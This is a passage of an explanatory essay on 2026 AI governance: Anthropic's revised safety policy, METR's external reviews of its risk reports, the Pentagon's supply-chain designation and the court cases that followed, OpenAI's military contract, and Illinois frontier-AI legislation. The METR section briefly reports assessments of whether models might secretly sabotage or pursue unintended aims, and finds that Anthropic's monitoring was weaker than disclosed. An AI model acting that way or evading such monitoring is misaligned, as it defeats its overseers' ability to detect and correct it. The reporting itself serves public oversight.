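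After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that it had been flawed from the start. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf complained that the policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of harm that chatbots already cause, and that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". The first complaint is a fair description, since neither version was designed to protect people from discrimination or surveillance. Anthropic deals with other harms in separate policies.

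The most prominent attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accused the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It said Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the former OpenAI researcher Gretchen Krueger, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development. The published list of prominent signers named no current Anthropic employee.

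*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the center's supporting charges, which were that Anthropic advertised self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, "quietly" dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. There is good evidence that Anthropic dropped the commitment, but it did so openly, publishing the new policy with a long explanation of where the old one had failed. The lobbying charge is partly true. Anthropic obtained several cuts to SB 1047, but it later endorsed SB 53 when OpenAI did not. Some signers also had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic because they ran their own AI businesses.

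By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Investors do not seem to have minded, since Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic replaced the fixed commitment with disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must have outsiders review the reports once its models are capable enough. Anthropic began this practice under the old policy. To prepare for duties that policy might later impose, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* whether the company's models might secretly act against human interests. Anthropic published criticism of the pilot by two of its employees and by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

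Reviews since then have been useful and sometimes critical. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate research. METR expected the company to revise the public version.

The August report dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out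 of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review based on one internal document, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication or redact any part of it. The company redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such a critical review. But readers cannot know in advance whether a company will use its veto, and if it does, they may never hear of the review.

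A fortnight later METR published the results of a deeper investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

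That dispute also counts against the old policy. If Anthropic and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, an automatic pause would have depended on who made the judgement, which under the 2023 policy was Anthropic. The company also keeps changing the thresholds. In April 2026 it specified that its threshold for automated research meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity. Doubling the pace of progress is probably harder, because progress also depends on computing power. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Each change may have good technical reasons, but a company that is free to move a threshold can avoid crossing it.

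### What the promise achieved

Anthropic is not known to have paused training under the 2023 commitment. The policy's clearest effect was on safeguards. Anthropic says the need to meet ASL-3 led it to build better classifiers, and other companies have since introduced similar defences against biological weapons. Anthropic might have built some of them anyway, since no company wants its chatbot linked to an attack, but a deadline that its own staff could point to probably sped up the work.

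The policy also gave legislators a model. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks of this kind as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This may prove to be the policy's most lasting effect, although the two American laws adopted the duty to publish a framework but not the duty to pause.

Anthropic found the ASL-3 safeguards affordable, and it withdrew its promise to pause before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to be very expensive or impossible. Google likewise kept its weapons pledge while doing so meant giving up little business. A voluntary commitment can make a company do earlier or more thoroughly what it can already afford. It is much less likely to hold when keeping it would mean losing to competitors, which is when the public would most need it.

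Changing the policy requires the approval of Anthropic's board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. These checks did not prevent the February rewrite, and SB 53 would not have prevented it either, because it leaves the content of the policy to the developer. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

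## Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on 24 February 2026, the day the company's weaker safety policy took effect. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it from defence work under laws written mainly to keep hostile suppliers out of government systems. Anthropic had just withdrawn its promise to pause because its competitors would not pause too, but it kept these two limits even though OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's work on the day the deadline expired.

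### What Anthropic already allowed

Anthropic accepted military work but set limits on it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

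Amodei explained both red lines in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wanted the limit on surveillance because agencies can buy data about Americans without a warrant and use AI to build profiles from it. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, because he thought current models were not reliable enough to control them. He also thought such weapons might become critical to national defence, and had offered to help the Pentagon improve them, but it had not accepted.

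These limits were narrow. The surveillance limit protected Americans but not foreigners, and the weapons limit did not cover partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine. Anthropic might also drop the weapons limit once the technology improved. The company had no technical means of enforcing either limit, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If an officer broke the terms, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or the press.

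### The demand and the deadline

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Amodei kept negotiating by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the court found their exchanges consistently respectful.

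On 3 January American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The press later reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that the episode created "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei confirmed before the Pentagon took any action that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

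At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since they treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it.

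Anthropic refused on 26 February. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's latest offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (DW). However, the Pentagon would not promise in writing to avoid these uses. The two sides may also have meant different things by "surveillance", because the analysis of purchased data that worried Amodei is largely legal.

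At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

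### What the designation does

A supply-chain designation lets the government refuse a product because somebody might tamper with it. The typical case would be a router whose manufacturer is under the influence of a foreign intelligence service, which could hide a program in the router to copy military messages. In 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

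Hegseth used two laws, which is why two court cases followed, according to the law firm Jones Walker. One is section 3252, a defence statute. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which applies across federal procurement.

Section 3252 allows the defence secretary to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems, including as a subcontractor. A contractor that builds a command system would have to remove Claude from it, but could still use Claude to write its advertisements. Hegseth's announcement went much further and, taken literally, would have forced Amazon, which sells computing to both Anthropic and the Pentagon, to give up one of these customers. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this.

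The Pentagon could also have ended its agreement with Anthropic and bought from another supplier. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) called the designation "political theater" that "will not stick", an assessment that has so far proved partly right.

### The letter from Google and OpenAI staff

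While Anthropic was refusing, the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together". They wanted both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The signers thought the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in. A company that refuses alone may lose the work to a rival. The letter could show each company how the other's staff felt, but it could not bind either to refuse.

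The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). An early count in The Decoder was 175 from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By 28 February, the letter had 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI (mr-branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026)). The total was nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026), and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost a thousand.

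The letter spread quickly, but only a small part of either workforce signed it. By 28 February, about 0.3% of Google's staff had signed. At OpenAI, 93 employees had signed, far fewer than the 700 who threatened to leave over Altman's dismissal in 2023, when the company was several times smaller. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, so the letter had almost no time to influence that decision. Google signed its own classified deal two months later.

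### The employees' court brief

After Anthropic sued, 38 OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting it in the California case, and staff from the two companies filed another in the appeals court in Washington on 13 March. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand AI and its potential for catastrophic misuse. The employees were asking a court to restrain the government, whereas the letter had called on employers to change policy.

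Rita Lin, the judge in California, cited the brief twice in her ruling for Anthropic. She used it to support her finding that the Pentagon's actions would discourage others from speaking. The government did not dispute that point, so the brief probably did not decide the case.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists many other supporters of Anthropic, including retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the ACLU and a group of Catholic theologians. TechNet, the trade group that had opposed California's SB 53, also supported the company. Both positions fit the industry's self-interest, because technology companies benefit from lighter regulation and from limits on the government's power to punish a supplier.

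### OpenAI's agreement

Sam Altman had publicly sided with Anthropic on the main issue. On 26 February he told OpenAI's staff that the company shared Anthropic's red lines, and the next day he said on television that the Pentagon should not be threatening AI companies with the Defense Production Act. That night he announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. In a post quoted by techyes, he wrote that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on surveillance and weapons. He said it "reflects them in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement".

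OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) published some of the contract. The contract permits use for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected, and adds limits that mostly refer to existing law and policy. OpenAI said the agreement nevertheless had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer other companies the same terms, and had told the government that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk.

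Neither company has published its whole contract, but the public wording and the court record allow a partial comparison.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | A usage policy with restrictions; Anthropic offered to drop all but two | "All lawful purposes", with qualifications |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
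| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate red line | The model may not take decisions that the same rules reserve for a person |
| Control of the model in use | None after delivery | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters |
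| Detecting misuse | Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests | OpenAI relies on filters and on staff with security clearances |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons differ more than they appear to. OpenAI's limit applies only where existing rules require human control, and the Pentagon directive cited in its contract does not ban fully autonomous weapons. The directive requires testing, senior review of some systems, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If the rules did not require human control of a particular weapon, only Anthropic's limit would prohibit its use.

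OpenAI says the Pentagon cannot loosen the contract's limits by changing its own rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. This is hard to check, because the published wording gives a date for the directive but not for "Department policy" in general. OpenAI also argues that an autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which its cloud-only arrangement rules out. The arrangement does reduce the risk, especially where an enemy jams communications, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for drones that have a working connection.

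OpenAI has the better argument about enforcement. It criticised other companies for reducing their technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, and the court record suggests this was true of Anthropic. The version of Claude made for national security had a monitor that scored requests for risk, but it could not block them and Anthropic could not read the scores. OpenAI accepted weaker wording but kept more ways to detect a breach. It will still miss some breaches, because a request to analyse someone's travel records may look the same whether the person is a foreign spy or an American protester.

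### Whether OpenAI's staff changed the contract

On 2 March, three days after the announcement, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on surveillance to their agreement. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from companies. This addressed the gap in the law that Amodei had described on 26 February. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

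The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still limit the protection. An American whose records turn up in an investigation of foreigners might not be covered, because nobody set out to track that person. OpenAI announced no change to the weapons clause.

Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed and that its announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Staff objections probably contributed to the amendment, since dozens of employees had signed the open letter and the company needed to keep them. But lawyers and journalists had also criticized the wording, and some customers were deleting ChatGPT in protest. No public evidence shows how much each of these mattered. Although OpenAI was willing to revise the text, Altman reportedly told employees at a staff meeting the next day that the company did not get to make operational decisions for the military.

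Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned on 7 March. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. Her main complaint was that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the agreement was a workable way to support national security while keeping its red lines. OpenAI had amended the contract five days before she resigned, so her resignation cannot have caused that change, and the company is not known to have changed the contract again in response.

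The chief executives remained at odds. In an internal memo that became public on 4 March, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and some of the statements about it "straight up lies". He later apologised for the memo's tone. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, a remark that Fortune took as a veiled reply.

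### Two courts reach different conclusions

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In the California case, Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in that case on 26 March. PBS reported that the government responded by removing the labels and letting its employees and contractors keep using Claude. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful.

Lin held that section 3252 deals with covert sabotage by an adversary, not with a supplier that openly insists on a contract term. Hegseth had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the only one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

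The government's account of the danger kept changing. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. He dropped this claim in his next declaration, a week later. Anthropic had shown that it could not reach, alter or disable a model after delivering it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, although it conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its case then rested on distrust of Anthropic itself. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticising it in public. Michael had written in a memo that the risk had grown partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

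The federal appeals court in Washington, which had exclusive authority over the FASCSA designation, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). FASCSA covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that a bad motive is not necessary. Anthropic's inability to alter a delivered model was not enough to remove the risk, because the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves during training.

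Differences between the two statutes explain part of the conflict, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals judges held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. They had reasonable grounds for this, since Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing the Pentagon's business. The refusal could explain ending a contract, but trying to cut Anthropic off from every company that deals with the military looks much more like punishment, and the angry posts by Trump and Hegseth support Lin's conclusion.

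Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA was not meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI may have particular reason to worry, because it retains control of filters that can block the Pentagon's requests. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association, also criticised the ruling for increasing uncertainty for contractors.

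On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The request was still pending in late November. Meanwhile the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling prevents the government from enforcing the wider ban.

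### Who should decide what the military may do

The government, like the defenders of Google's contracts, argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that supplies a critical system while "reserv[ing] control over lawful military uses". An army cannot easily plan operations that depend on software that may be unavailable for certain tasks, particularly if it is unclear which tasks those are.

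Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025 lends this concern some support. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since an absolute ban would have allowed no exceptions. But in an emergency, this arrangement could have left an officer waiting for a company executive to answer the phone. A better contract would have defined the exceptions in advance.

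Anthropic replies that "lawful" is a poor limit where the law has not caught up with the technology, as with purchased data. No American statute specifically bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them. Amodei also objected that, whatever the law allowed, Claude might kill the wrong people.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy from another company. While other suppliers are willing, one company's refusal leaves the final decision with the government. If every leading developer refused, as the staff letter proposed, together they could prevent the military from using the best AI for something Congress had allowed. The democratic objection to red lines therefore becomes stronger as more companies adopt them. Congress could largely settle the matter by passing laws on purchased data and autonomous weapons, which would bind the Pentagon whichever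 company it used.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, more than 20 times the reported value of Google's part in Project Maven. It told the California court that it stood to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and billions of dollars of total revenue in 2026, if the measures took full effect. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

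Anthropic avoided the worst of these losses, largely because Lin suspended the measures within a month. The company also gained some customers. Claude went to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps the weekend after the refusal, ahead of ChatGPT. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. In November investors bought Anthropic's shares in a record offering. The refusal may have helped the company's reputation, but the quality of its models probably did more to attract customers and investors.

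Amodei could not have known in February that a judge would intervene so quickly. Anthropic accepted a much larger commercial risk than Google, Amazon or Microsoft did in the earlier disputes over military work and facial recognition. The decision also came from its leaders, who had set the limits before the open letter. It did little to restrict the Pentagon directly, since OpenAI, xAI and later Google were willing to supply it. Its clearest benefit to the public may be in OpenAI's contract, which would probably not mention purchased data if Anthropic had not raised the issue.

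## Illinois, campaign money and OpenAI's change of position

In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI developers from lawsuits over some catastrophes. By mid-May it had dropped the idea and endorsed another bill, which became the first state law to require annual outside audits of the largest developers. OpenAI employees had complained about the first bill. Some of them also gave money to political groups that opposed a super PAC financed by the company's president. Both disputes grew out of the industry's failure to persuade Congress to override state AI laws.

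### The push for preemption

Preemption was one of the industry's main requests to the White House in early 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main advocate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. In the autumn, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reported that Cruz and the industry were still pushing for preemption, and that AI safety advocates were debating whether to strike a deal.

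In December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. An order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal money, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Trump’s preemption executive order*. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to act, calling AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Congress had still not acted when Illinois took up the subject that spring.

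Supporters of a single national standard point out that people in all fifty states use the same models. If every state sets its own tests and deadlines, developers have to track the differences, which is hardest for small firms. A lobbyist for TechNet, the trade group that had opposed California's SB 53, told Illinois senators that their state risked becoming a "compliance outlier" that some companies would leave (Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons that state officials lack.

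The burden depends on how the laws differ. New York's deadline for reporting most serious incidents is shorter than California's, so a company can usually meet both by meeting New York's. Complying would be much harder if one state required a disclosure that another prohibited. The argument supports preemption only if Congress replaces the state laws with its own standard.

### Leading the Future and its opponents

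Part of the industry had meanwhile begun spending on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. It had received $75.8 million by the end of June 2026, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, had each given $12.5 million, together half of what they had pledged. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had fought SB 1047, gave $25 million each, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

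The network also includes a super PAC for Democratic races, another for Republican ones, and Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. In 2025 it and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for preemption.

Anthropic financed the other side, giving $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules and has ties to three super PACs (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs one of the super PACs, said the effort had already raised $30 million from other organisations. Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC founded by Democratic organisers with support from technology workers, had raised only about $742,000 by the end of June. Meta and Google have also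 backed super PACs, which had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races by May, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him before the Democratic primary on 23 June. Groups that wanted stronger AI rules spent more than $19 million supporting him. Bores narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly.

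Each side accused the other of buying the seat. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, said Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" were trying to send Bores to Congress (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). Bores said AI donors had set out to stop him because he had passed a strong safety law. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, called the race a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

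The result is poor evidence that voters rejected AI regulation, because Lasher had supported the RAISE Act too. Carson said before the vote, "We win either way." Leading the Future may still have discouraged other state legislators from sponsoring AI bills, since they saw a colleague face $8 million of hostile advertising. But the attacks also made Bores nationally known and helped draw more than twice as much money to his side.

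### The bill with a safe harbour

The Illinois dispute began on 4 February 2026, when Bill Cunningham, a leading Democrat in the state Senate, introduced SB 3444. In March, Transformer's *AI’s next big blue battleground* noted that the bill resembled an idea from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Cutinello's report on a 9 April hearing called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". Caitlin Niedermeyer, a member of Lehane's team, testified in support of it.

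The wording also points to OpenAI. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could qualify for protection by accepting the EU's requirements for general-purpose models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. In August 2025 OpenAI had asked California to recognise much the same alternatives, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025).

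The text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), dealt with "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

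- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- it published a report summarising its risk assessments when it released the model.

The two publication conditions would not have applied if the developer foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

The first condition matters most. Victims of an accident usually sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Recklessness is harder to prove because it generally means the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

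The safe harbour could have given a developer more protection after a worse disaster. Suppose a developer that had met the publication conditions carelessly misconfigured the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, and a customer used the model to kill 150 people. The families would have had to prove recklessness. If the attack had killed 90 people and injured nobody else, the safe harbour would not have applied, and the families could have sued for negligence.

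A safe harbour can be good policy if it rewards companies for precautions they would otherwise neglect, and SB 3444 did give them a reason to accept federal testing. But OpenAI would have received the protection largely for things it was already doing. It had already signed the EU's Code of Practice and was among the first companies to make a voluntary agreement with the federal testing centre, as OpenAI (2026) says in its policy agenda.

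OpenAI said the bill focused on reducing the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Legal scholars criticized it. Anat Lior of Drexel University explained in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that the law often holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said developers would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement. By contrast, the law makes nuclear operators pay for accidents regardless of fault, and industry insurance pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Charlie Bullock of LawAI suggested that AI companies should have to carry insurance too, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the risks.

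Anthropic announced its opposition in mid-April, calling the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This was an exaggeration, since developers would have remained liable for reckless conduct and for smaller disasters. Anthropic's opposition was consistent with its 2024 position on SB 1047, that developers should share the liability after a catastrophe. It supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which combined safety plans with liability for some harm to children.

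### How SB 315 became law

Cunningham was already backing away from his own proposal. In an email that Politico reported on 14 April, he wrote that it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said its polling had found that 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. (A question about exempting companies from liability invites the answer no, but few legislators would want to defend the other side of it.)

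In mid-May OpenAI disowned the safe harbour and endorsed SB 315, whose main sponsor in the Senate was Mary Edly-Allen, another Democrat. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company may have "seen which way the wind is blowing". Senators had created SB 315 by replacing the entire text of an older bill, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May and the next day returned SB 3444 to the committee that assigns bills. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote on SB 3444 at any stage.

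Only five senators voted against SB 315, and the House passed it unanimously. The legislature finished work on the bill on 29 May, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July with Anthropic representatives present (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

Most of the law follows SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The important addition is the yearly audit, which Californian legislators had removed from SB 53 in 2025. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it works as follows:

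1. From 2028, each large frontier developer hires an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The developer gives the auditor whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking.
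3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety and disclosure duties, describes any material departures from them, and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

As in a financial audit, the company chooses and pays its auditor, so it could replace a strict one with a more agreeable one the following year. Wisor identified a more basic limit, which is that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass while releasing a risky model. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Critics of SB 1047 had made a similar complaint, but in Illinois auditors and developers have until 2028 to work out what a good audit involves.

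The 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents and the maximum fines are the same as in New York. Private citizens cannot sue for a violation of the Act, but they keep their rights under other laws, so the families in the nerve-agent example could still sue for negligence, however many people had died. SB 315 also preempts local regulation by barring Illinois cities from regulating frontier models.

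The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework begin a year later.

### The staff meeting and the June statement

Lehane, who directs OpenAI's lobbying, is a former Democratic strategist and also worked with the cryptocurrency industry. Some employees had long been uneasy about his methods. According to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a former staff member said colleagues were appalled by a press account of the crypto lobby's threats against its critics.

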